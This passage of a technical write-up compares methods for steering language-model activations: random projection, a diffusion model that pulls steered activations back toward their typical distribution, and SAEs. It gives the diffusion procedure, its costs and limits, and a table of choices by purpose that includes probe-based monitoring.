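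On two models, random projection raised the combined score for true and informative answers to truthfulness questions by 1.6 to 3.7 points over plain steering. The test had about 40 questions, each worth about 2.5 points, so the gain is equivalent to about one question. The multiple-choice results are the better reason to include random projection as a comparison for SAE steering.

### A diffusion model of activations

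Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, use a diffusion model to bring a steered activation back to where the model's activations normally lie. They trained it on a billion activations from the middle layer of a language model. During training, they mix each activation with random noise, and the network learns to predict the difference between the noise and the activation. To correct a steered activation, they follow these steps:

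1. Add the steering vector to get x + αv.
2. Rescale each coordinate using its usual average and standard deviation.
3. Mix the result, call it y, with random noise ε in equal parts to get 0.5y + 0.5ε.
4. Remove the noise in about 20 small steps. At each step, the network predicts the difference between the noise and a clean activation, and the program moves the vector a short way in the opposite direction.
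5. Undo the rescaling and let the language model continue from the result.

The noise hides fine detail, so the network fills in typical detail instead. Strong features such as the steered concept mostly survive, while unusual combinations that the steering created tend to disappear. Adding more noise in step 3 corrects more of the damage but loses more of the original.

Luo and colleagues also ran unsteered activations through steps 2 to 5 on Llama 8B. This raised cross-entropy by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for an SAE's reconstruction. On the chat version of the model, the increases were 0.086 and 0.222. But the diffusion figures depend on how much noise is added. With no noise, the method would return the activation unchanged, so the comparison doesn't show that diffusion does less harm than an SAE for the same amount of filtering.

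The steering results are more relevant. Luo and colleagues steered Llama 8B with 500 randomly chosen SAE latents, and a language model rated the answers for fluency and how well they expressed the concept. With the diffusion correction, answers that expressed the concept equally well were more fluent. The correction also improved steering toward three personality traits in the chat model. In tests on a smaller model, it helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation, so there is less to gain when steering is weak.

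For Llama 8B, the method requires roughly eight times as much computation as the language model itself, because the method's network has 3.4 billion parameters and runs about 20 times per token.

It also has no named parts to keep or drop, so a developer can't tell it to remove content about gender and keep content about medicine, or see which concepts it removed. The network's internal units respond to recognizable concepts. On the 113 classification tasks from the probing study, the best single unit had an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.76 for the best SAE latent. But the output isn't a sum of contributions from these units, so deleting one doesn't cleanly subtract a concept. A monitor could read the units, but it would have to outperform a full linear probe on the raw activation, not just a single latent.

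The diffusion model could also erase rare signals. Suppose a feature appears on one token in a million and adds L units along a direction in which rescaled activations otherwise barely vary. The mixing in step 3 halves both the feature and the noise, so the feature is still L times the noise's standard deviation. Observing the feature at its expected size multiplies the odds that it is present by e^(L²/2). To overcome starting odds of a million to one against, L²/2 must exceed ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, which requires an L of about 5.3. For a feature present on one token in a hundred, an L of about 3 is enough. Even an ideal denoiser with no other clues would therefore tend to remove a rare feature that it would keep if the feature were common.

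Luo and colleagues list loss of information as a limitation and suggest giving the network the clean activation as an extra input. They also suggest that a high diffusion loss might flag unusual activations. They didn't test this, and it could raise false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless text, as the SAE residual did.

### Choices by purpose

| Purpose | Start with | SAE to try | Tests to run |
|---|---|---|---|
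| Steering from few examples | A plain difference in means | One trained on text where the behavior is common; select latents on half of the pairs | Compare with a frozen-decoder SAE, random projection and a direct prompt |
| Editing a running model | A small edit added to the unfiltered activation | One trained on text as varied as the real inputs; keep e | Test all the edits together; add the diffusion correction if strong steering makes the text incoherent and the computation is affordable |
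| Monitoring | A linear probe on raw activations | One trained on the kind of text the monitor will read, including examples of the rare harm; use it for a second probe | Count missed detections on new kinds of prompts at the intended false-alarm rate |
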